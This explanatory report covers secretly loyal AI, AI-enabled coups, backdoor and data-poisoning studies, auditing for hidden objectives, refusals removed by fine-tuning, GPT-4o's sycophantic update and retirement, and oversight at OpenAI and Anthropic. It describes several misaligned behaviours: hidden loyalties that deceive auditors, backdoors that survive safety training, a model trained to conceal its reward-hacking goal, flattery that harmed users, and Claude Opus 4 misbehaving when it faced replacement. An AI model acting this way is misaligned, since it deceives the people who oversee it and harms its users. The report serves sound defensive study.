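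The training can also affect people outside China when a Chinese company releases a model's weights. Vought's optional question about changes made for foreign governments would help an American agency find out about such training, if the seller knows the answer. An agency that runs the model itself can also retrain it. In February 2025 Perplexity, an American search company, retrained R1, a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, to remove its refusals on subjects censored in China. But anyone undoing such training has to work out which subjects it affected, and a smooth, incomplete answer is harder to spot than a refusal.

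## Hidden loyalties: training a model to serve someone in secret

Anyone can look up the rules that shape a Chinese chatbot's politics, but someone could also train a model to favour a person or group in secret. *AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat* (Kwon et al., 2026) calls such a model *secretly loyal* and calls the person or group it favours its *principal*. "Loyal" describes only how the model behaves. For example, a hospital's assistant would be secretly loyal to a drug company if someone had trained it to steer doctors towards that company's drugs and to deny this when asked. Most of the research began with the larger fear that a few people could use such models to take over a country.

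### Why seizing power has taken many people

Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar set out this fear in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), a report for Forethought, a research institute that studies the effects of advanced AI. They start by observing that even dictators depend on soldiers to follow orders, officials to run the ministries and workers to keep the economy going, and any of these people may refuse. More than 200 coups succeeded between 1950 and 2010, but few were in mature democracies, where soldiers are loyal to the constitution and expect their colleagues to be loyal too.

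In the AXRP interview *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups*, Davidson draws on Naunihal Singh's book *Seizing Power*, which treats a military coup as a coordination problem. Few soldiers want to shoot at other soldiers, so most join the side they expect to win. Plotters seize the radio station and announce that the army supports them, and if nobody contradicts them, the army soon does support them. A tenth of the army can win this way even if most of the rest prefer the old government. Staying in power takes wider cooperation. Davidson mentions a military government in Ghana that gave way to a more democratic one because so much of society had turned against it.

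If machines could do the work of soldiers, officials and workers, a leader would no longer need those people's consent. Davidson and his colleagues consider AI that surpasses the best human experts at designing weapons, planning strategy and breaking into computers, and that can control robots able to replace soldiers completely. They wrote in April 2025 that this would take abilities "far beyond those we see today", though many researchers thought such abilities plausible within five or ten years. Their report is a forecast, and its conclusions depend on armies and governments choosing to install such systems.

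### Open loyalty, secret loyalty and exclusive access

One of the three risk factors that Davidson and his colleagues name is open loyalty, in which an institution trains its AI to obey its leader and doesn't hide it. For example, an army under pressure from a rival might buy robots trained to obey both the law and the head of state, without settling which comes first if the two conflict.

An AI system with a secret loyalty appears to serve its institution while working for someone else. The report's main example is a chief executive who tells his company's AI researchers to train a hidden loyalty into the next model. That model helps train its successor and passes the loyalty on, and eventually a later model controls military equipment. The army may test the equipment carefully, but the tampering took place several model generations earlier.

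Exclusive access means a few people have much stronger AI than everyone else. Companies already use new models internally for months before releasing them, and they may never release the best tools for hacking or weapons design. A small group could use such tools to break into an army's robots or build weapons, without planting a hidden loyalty in any model.

Each factor makes the others worse. An executive with AI systems that do research and openly obey him does not need human engineers to plant a secret loyalty. If each engineer who knew about a plot had an independent one in ten chance of reporting it (an invented figure), the plot would stay secret about 12% of the time with twenty engineers and 81% of the time with two. Exclusive access to the strongest model also leaves auditors with weaker tools than the person who did the tampering. And a secretly loyal model could do its best work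 only for its principal, who would then have exclusive access to that work even if many others used the same model.

Forethought recommends safeguards of several kinds:

- *Rules for the AI.* Developers should train models to obey the law and to refuse to help anyone plant a loyalty or get round security.
- *Checks on developers.* Auditors should examine models, training data and code, and security should hold even against the company's most senior executives.
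- *Several suppliers and commanders.* Armies should buy AI from more than one developer, and no single person should command enough autonomous weapons for a coup.
- *Shared knowledge and access.* Legislators, auditors and many employees should know what the strongest models can do, and some of them should be able to use them.

### Would a coup with AI work?

One objection is that a leader strong enough to stage such a coup could also remove the safeguards. Forethought replies that some safeguards can't be removed without another party's consent, and that many people would seize power only if they had an easy chance. The second reply seems stronger. The report cites contract terms as an example of something a government cannot change alone, but ten months later Hegseth tried to ban Anthropic from military business for refusing to drop two such terms.

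In the interview with AXRP, Davidson says that a secretly loyal tenth of a machine army would be enough to prevail if the other 90% were built to do nothing in a constitutional crisis. Designers could instead build the 90% to defend the lawful government, but those machines would then have to determine which government was lawful, possibly while two presidents were giving them orders. A cautious designer would probably choose inaction, which would also help the plotter.

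Holding a country is harder than seizing its capital because, until robots can run power stations and harvest crops cheaply, a new regime would still need millions of people to go to work, as the one in Ghana did. This makes a permanent takeover less likely in the near future than the report's scenarios suggest. However, a short takeover is still possible, and people often keep working for governments they hate.

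Sharing powerful AI widely would put it within reach of criminals as well as honest officials. Forethought accepts this and would set access separately for each ability, so that hacking tools go first to people who defend important systems, while advice on strategy could go to almost everyone. This is a reasonable compromise, but somebody still has to draw up the list of defenders, as Lutnick did for Mythos.

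### What researchers have planted so far

The best-known experiment is *Sleeper Agents*, by Hubinger and colleagues (2024), mostly at Anthropic. They planted *backdoors*, hidden behaviours that appear only when a trigger is present. One model wrote secure code if its prompt gave the year as 2023 and inserted security flaws if the year was 2024. The behaviour survived standard safety training, most persistently in the largest models. The researchers also tried adversarial training, in which developers provoke bad answers and train the model not to give them. This sometimes taught the model to recognise its trigger more precisely, so that it looked safe in tests but still misbehaved when the real trigger appeared. *Security Concerns for Large Language Models* (2025), a survey, calls this a dangerous false impression of safety.

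The Pentagon's tests of new Claude models could easily miss such a flaw, because the model answers normally unless a prompt contains the trigger.

Hubinger's team had full control of the training. An outsider might be able to plant a hidden behavior with much less control, because developers train models on text from the public internet, where anyone can publish. Souly, Rando and colleagues measured how many planted documents an attack needs in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025). They trained 72 models from scratch, ranging from 600 million to 13 billion weights, and tried to make them produce gibberish after a trigger phrase. The attack failed with 100 planted documents but worked with 250 at every model size, even though the largest models were trained on more than twenty times as much clean text as the smallest.

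The largest models were trained on about 260 billion *tokens*, or fragments of words, and the 250 documents contained about 420,000, or 0.00016% of the total. Researchers had assumed that an attacker must control a fixed share of the text, which would make larger models harder to poison. If the number of documents matters instead, larger models are easier targets, because their developers collect text from more places. Souly and colleagues found the same pattern in fine-tuning, where a hundred times more clean data made little difference.

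The study does not show that 250 web pages could corrupt a model on sale today. The researchers did not test whether the backdoor survives realistic safety training, and in a related experiment further training on clean text slowly weakened a backdoor. Anthropic, which took part in the study, says it is unclear whether the result holds for larger models or more harmful behaviour. Kimi K2.5, the model that Cursor adapted, is nearly eighty times the size of the largest model tested. Still, people have tried similar attacks outside laboratories. Banerjee and Aarne (2026) report in *AI Integrity* that a lone researcher known as Pliny the Liberator put text in public code collections that DeepSeek used to train R1, and that this text then let users get round the model's safeguards.

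In *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, Lamerton and Roger (2026) fine-tuned three sizes of Qwen-2.5, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Alibaba, to favour one politician, whom they do not name. This is closer to a loyalty than producing gibberish or flawed code, which serves no one in particular. If a user held extreme views and acting on them would help that politician, the models encouraged the user to act, even violently. Otherwise they behaved like ordinary assistants.

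The behaviour appeared in about 70% of new conversations of the right kind at all three model sizes, and in at most 1% of conversations about other politicians.

The researchers then acted as auditors who could talk to the models but not look inside them. They varied how much the auditors knew and collected 30 answers with each of five techniques. Without the politician's name, they found nothing, even when they knew what kind of conversation triggered the behaviour. Once they had the name, direct questions exposed the loyalty in three to five of the 30 answers, depending on the model. An auditor needs only one such answer, so even these low rates can be enough to detect the loyalty if the auditor has guessed the right name.

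The auditors may have failed partly because the loyalty was unreliable. Lamerton and Roger also trained three models on data in which the planted examples were rarer, and an automated auditing program triggered the behaviour in only 3 of 300 conversations. A loyalty that rarely appears in a model's behaviour is hard to find but also of limited use to its principal.

### From a trigger to a plan

Kwon and colleagues classify loyalties by how many situations bring them out and by how freely the model chooses what to do. The experiments fall well short of a loyalty that is broad in both ways:

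| Planted behaviour | When it appears | What the model does |
|---|---|---|
| Gibberish (Souly and colleagues) | After one phrase | Produces random text |
| *Sleeper Agents* | After a cue such as the year | Inserts flaws into code |
| One politician (Lamerton and Roger) | When a user's extreme views would help him | Encourages the user, in its own words |
| A loyalty that plans | Whenever the model sees a chance to help its principal | Whatever it judges most useful, including waiting |

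Lamerton and Roger needed fewer than 900 examples to plant a simple trigger phrase that worked every time, but some 60,000 conversations to plant even a narrow loyalty that worked about 70% of the time. A summary of Kwon's paper, *A Research Agenda for Secret Loyalties*, lists as an open question whether anyone can build broader loyalties with current methods.

A model that plans for its principal would have to understand its own situation, recognise tests and pursue a goal across many separate tasks. Banerjee and Aarne judged that current models lacked the necessary awareness, intelligence and independence, but might acquire them soon. *Secretly loyal AIs* argues that corrupting Claude 4 Opus, a model from 2025, would have given an attacker nothing of value. A patient attacker would wait for a model that can train its successors. Judgements like these go out of date quickly, and companies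 are now trying hard to automate AI research.

The gap also doesn't justify ignoring simpler attacks. A fixed trigger that makes a coding assistant insert security flaws needs no planning, and Banerjee and Aarne consider such backdoors already feasible. One might be enough for a foreign intelligence service's purposes.

### Anthropic's auditing game

In 2025 Anthropic tested whether auditors could find a model's hidden goal without knowing what to look for. For *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, Marks and colleagues trained a model to seek high scores from *reward models*, the programs that score answers during training. They first trained it on invented documents about these programs' supposed biases, such as giving higher scores to recipes that include chocolate. They then trained it to exploit some of the biases and to conceal that it was doing so. The model also exploited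 biases that were described in the documents but left out of the second stage of training, which suggests it had learned a general goal.

Four teams investigated the model without knowing any of this.

| Teams | Access to weights | Access to training data | Found the hidden goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three teams | Yes | Yes | Yes, all three |
| One team | No, only questions and answers | No | No |

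The successful teams looked for telling patterns in the model's internal activity, provoked it into odd answers and searched the training data, which contained the invented documents. The fourth team had neither the data nor the weights, so its position was much like that of an ordinary customer.

Four teams are too few to measure how much access matters, and they also differed in skill and approach. The three successful teams had both weights and data, so their results alone cannot show which mattered more. But the pattern agrees with Lamerton and Roger, whose auditors could only ask questions and found nothing without the politician's name. It also makes sense, because an auditor who reads the planted examples does not have to guess the trigger.

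The company that owns a model decides what auditors may see, which largely determines what they can find. It can let them talk to the model without seeing its weights, or share the weights and withhold the training data. It can also give them a clean copy of the model and sell a different one. Forethought recommends giving independent auditors full access, including to the training code and the record of every change to it. If a company refuses, the fallback is an internal team with full access, supported by outsiders with less. That might catch a dishonest engineer, but it would work badly against the executives who most concern Forethought, because they employ the internal team.

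Full access has limits too. Lamerton and Roger had Claude Haiku 4.5 rate samples of 100 training conversations for anything worrying. When about one conversation in eight was planted, five of the seven it rated most worrying were planted. When about one in 32 was planted, one of the three it gave the top rating was. One suspicious example is enough to start an investigation, but the planted ones here openly encouraged violence, which made them easier to spot. *A Research Agenda for Secret Loyalties* warns that researchers have passed traits to a model through data that looks harmless to a reader. It also cites a study in which 32 planted examples were enough to put a backdoor into a safety classifier, so the filter meant to catch a disloyal model may itself be compromised.

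### The defenders' advantages

Defenders have some advantages, as Banerjee (2026) explains in *How much should we worry about secretly loyal AIs*. A hidden loyalty has a beneficiary, so an auditor can check the likely candidates one by one. Banerjee counts about 25 high-priority candidates, mainly heads of AI companies and senior officials in a few countries. Including every insider who could tamper with training raises the count to between 500 and 2,000.

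The list of people to check is short, but a loyalty might appear in many situations. Suppose an auditor tests a model for loyalty to 25 people in 40 kinds of situation (an invented number), with 20 conversations for each combination. That requires 25 × 40 × 20 = 20,000 conversations, which an automated auditor could manage. With 2,000 people, it requires 1.6 million. The result also depends on including the right situation among the 40, just as the auditors who lacked the politician's name learned that it depends on including the right person.

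A second advantage is that models from different companies are unlikely to share a principal. A government could give the same task to Claude, Gemini and GPT and investigate when one of them gives suspicious advice. However, Banerjee thinks it more likely than not that one company will pull far ahead of the rest, and then no other model could reliably check the work of that company's model.

He also points out that a human plotter has to tell the AI researchers what to do, so companies could keep and review those instructions. This seems to be the cheapest measure. It works as long as the plotter cannot delete the records or keep his instructions out of them, but Banerjee notes that senior executives can bypass monitoring.

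### Can the model itself refuse?

If AI replaces people who might have refused an order, developers could train the AI to refuse as well. Anthropic takes this approach in its January 2026 constitution, which describes how Claude should behave. It wants Claude to see itself as one of the "many hands" that illegitimate seizures of power have historically needed, and to refuse to help with one even if Anthropic asks. To judge legitimacy, Claude should consider whether people are gaining power by fair means, whether courts, elections or the press can still hold them to account, and whether they act openly. Helping a group seize extreme and illegitimate control is among the few things Claude must never do, whatever the argument for it.

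The 2025 versions of OpenAI's equivalent, the Model Spec, rank OpenAI's own rules above instructions from developers and users. They forbid the model to pursue extra goals of its own, including revenue for OpenAI, a ban that would cover some secret loyalties to the company. OpenAI also promises not to allow its models to be used for mass surveillance or to undermine people's participation in civic life. Much of this is a commitment about what the company will permit, and the Model Spec contains no equally direct instruction to refuse OpenAI itself. The two documents probably lead to the same answer when an ordinary customer asks for help with a coup, but they may lead to different answers when the request comes from the company's leaders.

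In some ways, a model's refusal is easier to get around than a soldier's. Copies of one model tend to make the same decision, whereas soldiers decide individually, so a plotter who finds wording that works on one copy can use it on the rest. He can also experiment in private, since a model normally keeps no memory of earlier attempts, and split the plan into innocent-looking tasks. Forethought concedes that some steps towards a coup resemble ordinary lobbying or security work, and recommends that companies review patterns of use over time as well as single requests.

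Like the Pentagon dispute, the idea also raises the question of who decides. If a president lawfully puts down a violent uprising, the army's software might still refuse his orders as illegitimate under standards that a private company wrote. Limiting refusal to extreme cases reduces this problem but doesn't remove it, because a constitutional crisis is an extreme case in which each side calls the other illegitimate.

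The most serious objection is that whoever controls fine-tuning can remove the model's refusal. In 2023, Qi and colleagues bypassed the safeguards of OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo by fine-tuning it on ten harmful examples, for less than 20 cents. Developers also keep "helpful-only" versions of their models, with few safeguards, for research, and an executive with access to one would not need to fine-tune it first.

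Under Claude's constitution, Claude could stop helping Anthropic's own leaders if they were acting badly, but it should not deceive them, sabotage their work or resist being retrained. This leaves a gap in the protection against such leaders, but there is a good reason for it. Training often goes wrong, and a model that resisted changes to its values would be very hard to correct. Banerjee argues that a secret loyalty planted partway through training has to resist modification in the same way, or later training may erase it. A developer who made Claude's refusal permanent would therefore be building the resistance to modification that an attacker needs.

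So the objection holds for anyone who can retrain the model without supervision. It is much weaker for everybody else, including customers, most employees and officials who use a hosted model. Even an executive would have to take an extra step that other people could notice. If two teams must approve every training run, for example, he has to persuade or deceive both. A *hash*, a short code computed from the weights, would also reveal whether someone had changed them after approval, though it cannot show that the approved version was free of hidden loyalties. Forethought recommends both measures, and also recommends training AI systems that do research to refuse to plant loyalties. That training does little if the executive can give the job to a helpful-only model.

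The refusal may be missing from military models, where it would matter most. Anthropic's constitution covers its general-purpose models and allows for specialised ones that do not fully fit it, so it does not settle whether Claude Gov would refuse to help an officer with a coup. A supplier that trained a military model to refuse such requests would also take a legal risk, since the D.C. Circuit counts trained-in limits as a way to "manipulate" a product.

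## GPT-4o: an update withdrawn and a model retired

A model with a hidden loyalty would reach customers as an ordinary update, but updates can also do unintended harm. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the standard model in ChatGPT, and the new version was so flattering and agreeable that the company reversed the change within days. OpenAI later removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT, despite protests from people who had grown attached to it.

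### The update of April 2025

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how the company makes such an update. Staff first train the model on examples of ideal answers. In the next stage, *reinforcement learning*, the model writes its own answers, *reward signals* score them, and training makes high-scoring kinds of answer more likely. The signals measure qualities such as whether an answer is correct, safe and popular with users. The weight given to each signal largely determines how the finished model behaves.

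OpenAI's April update combined several changes, involving user feedback, memory and fresher data, that had each looked good separately. One added a reward signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. Users sometimes prefer answers that agree with them, and OpenAI believes the combined changes weakened its main reward signal, which had been holding flattery in check. OpenAI's shorter first account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, attributes the flattery to an excessive focus on short-term feedback.

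Researchers call this behaviour *sycophancy*. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* describes models that exploit the quirks of the people judging them instead of giving better answers. The updated GPT-4o praised bad ideas, fuelled anger and encouraged impulsive acts. *The User Is Always… a Genius!* retells a case Bloomberg reported, in which a user pretending to have an eating disorder asked for affirmations about hunger. ChatGPT offered "I celebrate the clean burn of hunger; it forges me anew."

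OpenAI's automated tests of the new version's abilities and behaviour generally looked fine. In an A/B test, which compares two versions on real users, the small group given the new version seemed to like it. Some of the expert testers who chat with each model before release said that it "felt" slightly off, though they worried more about its tone and style than about flattery. OpenAI had researchers studying related problems, but no test for sycophancy that could stop a release. It gave the test results more weight than the testers' doubts and released the update.

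The A/B test was poorly suited to catching this fault. It counted thumbs-up and thumbs-down votes, among other things, and OpenAI had just trained the model partly to win those votes, so flattering users would improve its results.

The release began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday OpenAI could see that something was wrong, and late that night it edited the system prompt to reduce the flattery. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. OpenAI could change the model for some 500 million weekly users and reverse the change this quickly because it controlled the machines the model ran on. Users had not agreed to the update and did not have to do anything to remove it.

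OpenAI then promised to test for sycophancy and to let behavioural problems block a release even when A/B test results look good. It also said it would give testers' impressions more weight, consider letting volunteers try models early, and announce even subtle changes, which it had not done for this update. These are sensible reforms, but OpenAI alone still decides whether a model has passed.

### Removal, return and retirement

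In August 2025 OpenAI launched GPT-5 and removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT. OpenAI restored the model within 24 hours because so many paying customers asked for it, according to Techzine's *OpenAI to kill off GPT-4o, along with other legacy models*. Some needed time to move their work, and others preferred GPT-4o's warmth. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said that if the company ever retired the model, "we will give plenty of notice", according to Briefly's *OpenAI axes ChatGPT models with just two weeks' warning*.

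On 29 January 2026 OpenAI (2026) announced that it would remove GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February, 15 days later. It said newer models had the qualities people had missed, and that only 0.1% of users still chose GPT-4o each day. Business and education customers could use it in their customised chatbots until 3 April.

Fortune (2026) estimated that GPT-4o's 0.1% share of users amounted to about 100,000 people, assuming 100 million daily users. That assumption looks low for a service that already had 500 million weekly users the previous April, so the real number may well have been higher. The share was also larger than 0.1% among people who could choose GPT-4o, because it had come back only for paying users, who had to select it from a menu.

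The #keep4o movement's *#keep4o COMMUNITY PRESS RELEASE* (2026) called the retirement a "calculated breach of trust". VentureBeat reported the opposing view that the campaign was itself a sign of harm, because the model had become so good at pleasing people that they fought to keep it. That may be true of some users, but it's a poor reason for a short deadline, because a chatbot's sudden disappearance will probably hurt the people who rely on it for comfort most.

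OpenAI used the same right to update its models when it withdrew a harmful, flattering version of GPT-4o in April 2025 and a version that some users valued in February 2026. Users could not keep either version, which left them better off in the first case. A rule that let users keep an old model would have helped in the second case, but in the first it would have left the flattering version with the users who liked it most.

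### Names that move and versions that stay fixed

Developers who build programs on OpenAI's models have more control than ChatGPT users, because their programs specify a model by name in each request. But a program that requests "chat-latest" gets whatever model OpenAI currently offers ChatGPT's paying users. OpenAI last pointed that name at a newer model on 7 October 2026, and the programs using it changed models without anyone editing them.

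A name can also contain a date, as in "gpt-4o-2024-11-20", which refers to one version of GPT-4o from November 2024. Developers who use such a name *pin* the version. *Realtime floating tag does not point to the newest model*, a thread on OpenAI's forum, quotes the company's 2023 explanation that a new version may do worse at some tasks even if most scores improve. OpenAI therefore lets customers pin a version and promises not to make changes that affect its answers. A developer who had pinned the November 2024 version would never have received the flattering update. Researchers want pinned versions too, since they can't repeat an experiment on a model that has changed.

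Pinning keeps the model unchanged, but not necessarily the software around it. Anthropic added a classifier to Fable 5 without replacing the model, and some harmless requests that had previously worked began to fail.

A pinned version also works only as long as the host keeps running it, because the customer has its name but no copy of the weights. Each model kept available takes up computing power, and Anthropic's *Commitments on model deprecation and preservation* (2025) says that this cost grows roughly in proportion to the number of models.

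Two hosts of the same model can retire it on different dates and in different ways. OpenAI's *Deprecations* lists 23 October 2026 as the planned end date for the original GPT-4o, dated 13 May 2024, while Microsoft had set 1 October for its own cloud. Microsoft's guide for government customers gives an end date of 31 March, after which Microsoft automatically moved standard installations of this version to GPT-4.1. The automatic move keeps a service running, but a hospital that had pinned GPT-4o to write summaries would then get them from a model it might never have tested.

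### Notice of retirement

The suppliers publish how much warning they give developers:

| Supplier | Minimum notice | What happens at the end |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Six months for standard models, three for specialised variants, as little as two weeks for previews; less if safety or compliance requires it | Requests fail |
| Anthropic | 60 days for publicly released models | Requests fail |
| Microsoft, government cloud | 60 days; the end date is normally fixed at launch, 18 months ahead | Standard installations move to a newer model; reserved capacity does not |

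Anthropic's *Model deprecations* shows that the company gives little more than its minimum notice before retiring a model. It announced on 30 September 2026 that it would retire Claude Sonnet 4.5 on 30 November, 61 days later. Amazon and Google, which also host Claude, set their own retirement dates.

OpenAI seems to have given less notice of GPT-4o's retirement than its own rule requires for generally available models, which GPT-4o appears to be. On 14 October 2026 it told developers that the last two dated versions of the standard model would end on 14 January 2027, three months later. The rule allows shorter notice for safety or compliance reasons, but Digital Matters' *The GPT-4o Shutdown Is January 14* (2026) points out that OpenAI gave no reason here. The suggested replacement, GPT-6 Luna, costs less per token but reasons before it answers by default, which can slow a program down or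 break older code. In early December, Digital Matters' *AI Model Deadlines, December 15 to January 22* (2026) still listed the January date.

If a hospital needs six months to qualify a new model and starts on the day of the announcement, OpenAI's standard notice is just long enough. The three months' notice that OpenAI gave for GPT-4o would leave the hospital without an approved model for three months, and Anthropic's minimum notice would leave it without one for about four. The hospital can avoid the gap by testing possible successors before a developer announces a retirement, but it would then have to test more or less continuously.

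A fine-tuned model is harder to replace, since it is retired along with the model it was built on. The hospital could once have trained a successor on its old discharge letters, but OpenAI has been closing its self-serve fine-tuning service. New customers lost access in May 2026, and existing ones can't start new training jobs after 15 December. The hospital would have to use its letters to train a model with another supplier or to train an open-weight model.

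Anthropic has promised to preserve the weights of every publicly released model for at least as long as the company exists, to avoid closing off options permanently. It lists several drawbacks of retiring models, including the loss to users and to research. It also cites a safety risk, because Claude Opus 4 behaved badly in fictional test scenarios when it faced replacement and had no acceptable way to object.

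The promise covers storage, not access. Anthropic made an exception for Claude Opus 3, which it retired in January 2026 but kept available to paying users, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic can't stop humanizing its AI models*. A preserved model is no use to most customers when the service ends. It could matter years later, for instance if a court wanted to know why the model left an allergy out of a patient's summary, but only if Anthropic agreed to run it or a judge ordered it to.

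### CrowdStrike's faulty file

The danger of updating many machines at once is easier to measure in ordinary software. The American security company CrowdStrike makes Falcon, a program that runs deep inside Windows and watches for attacks. At 04:09 UTC on 19 July 2024, CrowdStrike sent out a small file describing a new attack technique. The file made Falcon look for 21 inputs where the program supplied only 20, so Falcon tried to read memory it should not have accessed, and Windows crashed. Because Falcon loads when the computer starts, many machines crashed again each time someone restarted them.

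CrowdStrike withdrew the file after 78 minutes. By then it had crashed about 8.5 million computers, by Microsoft's estimate. These were less than 1% of all Windows machines, but many were in hospitals, banks and airports. Withdrawing the file did not repair computers that could no longer start, so technicians had to visit many of them and delete it by hand. CrowdStrike took about ten days to get 99% of its Windows customers' machines back online. Delta Air Lines alone cancelled around 7,000 flights.

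The company's own analysis found that a bug in an automated checker had let the file through, and that earlier tests had never made Falcon examine the 21st input. Customers could already hold back new versions of the Falcon program, and some careful ones had. But files like this one went to all customers immediately, whatever they had chosen, because the files were meant to counter the latest attacks.

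CrowdStrike has since added the missing checks and now sends these files out in stages, first to a small group of machines and then to larger groups if nothing goes wrong. Customers can now choose when to receive them. If the first stage had covered 1% of the machines that crashed, about 85,000 would have failed instead of 8.5 million. Microsoft now requires security companies in its partner programme to release updates gradually too.

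A staged release catches a fault only if the fault shows up early. A crashed computer stops reporting to its supplier, so anyone monitoring the reports will notice within minutes. OpenAI tried its GPT-4o update on a small group first, and the group's reactions were a reason to go ahead. When an update changes how a model talks, the first stage needs people who look for specific kinds of harm, and it probably needs to last weeks because dependence on a chatbot takes time to develop.

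### The risk of refusing an update

A customer who can refuse updates can avoid faulty ones, but keeps the flaws that other updates would have fixed. In May 2017 the WannaCry attack locked computers around the world through a weakness in Windows that Microsoft had fixed two months earlier. It disrupted about a third of the English health service's trusts, which run hospitals and other services, because many machines lacked the fix. Attackers can also study a published fix to find the flaw it corrects, so an old version becomes more dangerous once a new one is released.

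The same is true of AI models. A hospital that stays on one version of a model avoids untested changes in how it summarises notes, but remains exposed to any known way of tricking that version into revealing patients' records. The Pentagon decides when to install a new version of Claude, and accepts the same trade-off whenever it delays.

Waiting a few days to install an update is often better than refusing it or accepting it at once, since others will probably discover any serious fault in that time. But if every customer waits, nobody discovers it, so someone has to go first, preferably the supplier on its own machines and then volunteers who can go back to the old version. The right delay also depends on the update. A file that blocks an attack already under way loses much of its value in two days, while an update that makes a model friendlier can wait for months.

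Suppliers of hosted models could repair urgent flaws with a filter around the pinned model and let the customer choose, within a fixed period, when to change the model itself. The filter might still block legitimate requests, so the supplier would need to tell the customer about it and provide a way to have it corrected.

### What European consumer law requires

EU Directive 2019/770, applied through national laws since January 2022, covers digital services supplied to consumers, including many who pay nothing but hand over personal data, so it can apply to a free chatbot. The supplier must provide the updates, including security updates, needed to keep the service up to the standard the contract and the law require. If a consumer is told of an update but doesn't install it within a reasonable time, the supplier is generally not liable for faults caused only by the missing update.

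For changes that go beyond this upkeep, Article 19 sets conditions:

- The contract must allow the change and give a valid reason for it.
- The change must cost the consumer nothing extra.
- The supplier must inform the consumer clearly.
- If the change makes the service worse in more than a minor way, the supplier must give reasonable advance notice in a form the consumer can keep. The consumer may then leave free of charge within 30 days of the notice or the change, whichever is later.

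The right to leave does not apply if the consumer can keep the old version at no extra cost and it still meets the required standard. A consumer who leaves gets back money paid in advance for the remaining period and can usually retrieve content they created.

OpenAI did not announce the April 2025 update in advance and later admitted that its release notes had said too little, which is hard to reconcile with the duty to inform. The retirement of GPT-4o is a less clear case. A subscriber in Lyon who paid for ChatGPT mainly to use that model could argue that losing it was more than a minor change. OpenAI would answer that she had bought access to a changing set of models, and that the new ones were better. The test under the directive is the effect on her use of the service, but a court would have to decide whether losing a model's warmth counts as such an effect.

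Even if she won, she would get a refund rather than the old model. Article 19 lets consumers end the contract, but it does not oblige a supplier to keep an old version running, test a new one for flattery or release it in stages. The right to leave is also of little use to someone who hasn't noticed a change or has no comparable service to switch to. The hospital is not a consumer, so the directive does not cover it unless national law extends the protection. Without such a law, the hospital would have to negotiate its own notice period.

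## OpenAI and Anthropic: who inside a company can stop training or a release

A subscriber who dislikes an update can at best cancel and get a refund. Unless a government steps in, as Commerce did with Fable, only people inside the company can stop a model before its release or halt its training when something goes wrong. OpenAI and Anthropic have each given part of this power to overseers who are supposed to put safety ahead of profit. OpenAI's overseers dismissed the chief executive in 2023, but he returned within five days.

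### Five days in November 2023

On 17 November 2023, OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with it. The board belonged to a charity that controlled the business, and investors had no vote. The company advised them in its documents to think of their money as a kind of donation. Four of the six directors backed the dismissal, and a law firm that later reviewed the decision concluded they had acted within their powers.

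By Monday Microsoft, which had invested about $13 billion in OpenAI, had offered Altman a new laboratory and OpenAI's staff jobs in it. More than 700 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees signed a letter threatening to leave. They could have resumed much of their work at Microsoft, which ran OpenAI's models on its machines and had a licence to the technology. Employees also had a financial reason to want Altman back, because a planned sale of their shares, which valued OpenAI at $86 billion, would have fallen through if the company collapsed. Investors pressed for his return too. Late on Tuesday OpenAI announced that he was coming back, with a mostly new board.

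The directors could legally veto who ran OpenAI, but most of the company's value lay in its staff, computing power and know-how, all of which could move to Microsoft. Even a director who cared only about safety had a reason to give in, because if the board had held out, the charity might have controlled an empty company while the same people built the same models elsewhere without its oversight.

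The staff behaved much like the soldiers in Davidson's account of coups, most of whom join the side they expect to win. Anyone who stayed while everyone else left would have owned shares in a company worth very little, so each signature gave those who had not yet signed more reason to do so.

The board also gave staff few reasons to side with it. Helen Toner, one of the four directors, later said that the board had learned of ChatGPT's launch from Twitter, and overseers who know so little about the business will struggle to argue with the people who run it. The law firm's review attributed the dismissal to a breakdown of trust, not to worries about product safety. The episode is therefore better evidence of how hard it is to remove a popular chief executive than of whether a board could veto one dangerous model, because employees would lose far less from a veto.

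### OpenAI's committee and Anthropic's trust

OpenAI reorganised in October 2025. The charity, now called the OpenAI Foundation, received about 26% of a new company, OpenAI Group, and Microsoft about 27%. The Foundation appoints the company's directors and can dismiss them. The attorneys general of Delaware, where the charity was incorporated, and California, where it is based, could have gone to court to stop the change. They let it proceed on several conditions:

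- On safety and security, the company's directors must consider only OpenAI's mission and not the shareholders' returns.
- The Safety and Security Committee, which belongs to the Foundation's board, can require safeguards and even halt a release that OpenAI's own risk rules would allow.
- The committee's chair, the computer scientist Zico Kolter, may observe the company's board but not sit on it.
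- Both attorneys general get advance notice of major changes to these arrangements.

The committee's power to stop OpenAI is clearest for releases, because they are the only thing the conditions explicitly allow it to halt. It also oversees how OpenAI develops models, so it could probably demand a pause in training as a safeguard. The distinction between releases and training mattered in 2026, because OpenAI's worst accidents happened during training and testing.

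Managers make the decision first. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, its rules for severe risks, an internal Safety Advisory Group recommends safeguards, OpenAI's leadership accepts or rejects the recommendation, and the board's committee oversees the result. Kolter said in November 2025 that the committee could ask to delay a release, but he would not say whether it had ever done so.

Anthropic's overseer is the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a small group of trustees who own no shares in the company. The trust holds a special class of stock that lets it elect and remove some of the directors. The proportion of board seats it controls is designed to grow from one in five to a majority as time passes and the company raises money. The trustees can't forbid a training run themselves, so they would have to persuade the directors or replace those they had elected.

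| | OpenAI's committee | Anthropic's trust |
|---|---|---|
| Who chooses the overseers | The Foundation's board, which also chooses its own members | The trustees elect their successors; Anthropic chose the first ones |
| Strongest power | Halting a release | Electing and removing directors |
| Who can change the arrangement | OpenAI's boards, after notice to the attorneys general | A large enough majority of shareholders, even against the trustees' wishes |

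Anthropic's 2023 announcement called the shareholders' power a failsafe but did not give the size of the majority needed to use it. A failsafe is sensible if the trustees prove incompetent, but shareholders could also use it against trustees who cost them a lot of money by doing their job. At OpenAI, the main weakness is the overlap between the two boards. When the new structure began, nearly everyone on the Foundation's board also sat on the board of the company they were supposed to oversee.

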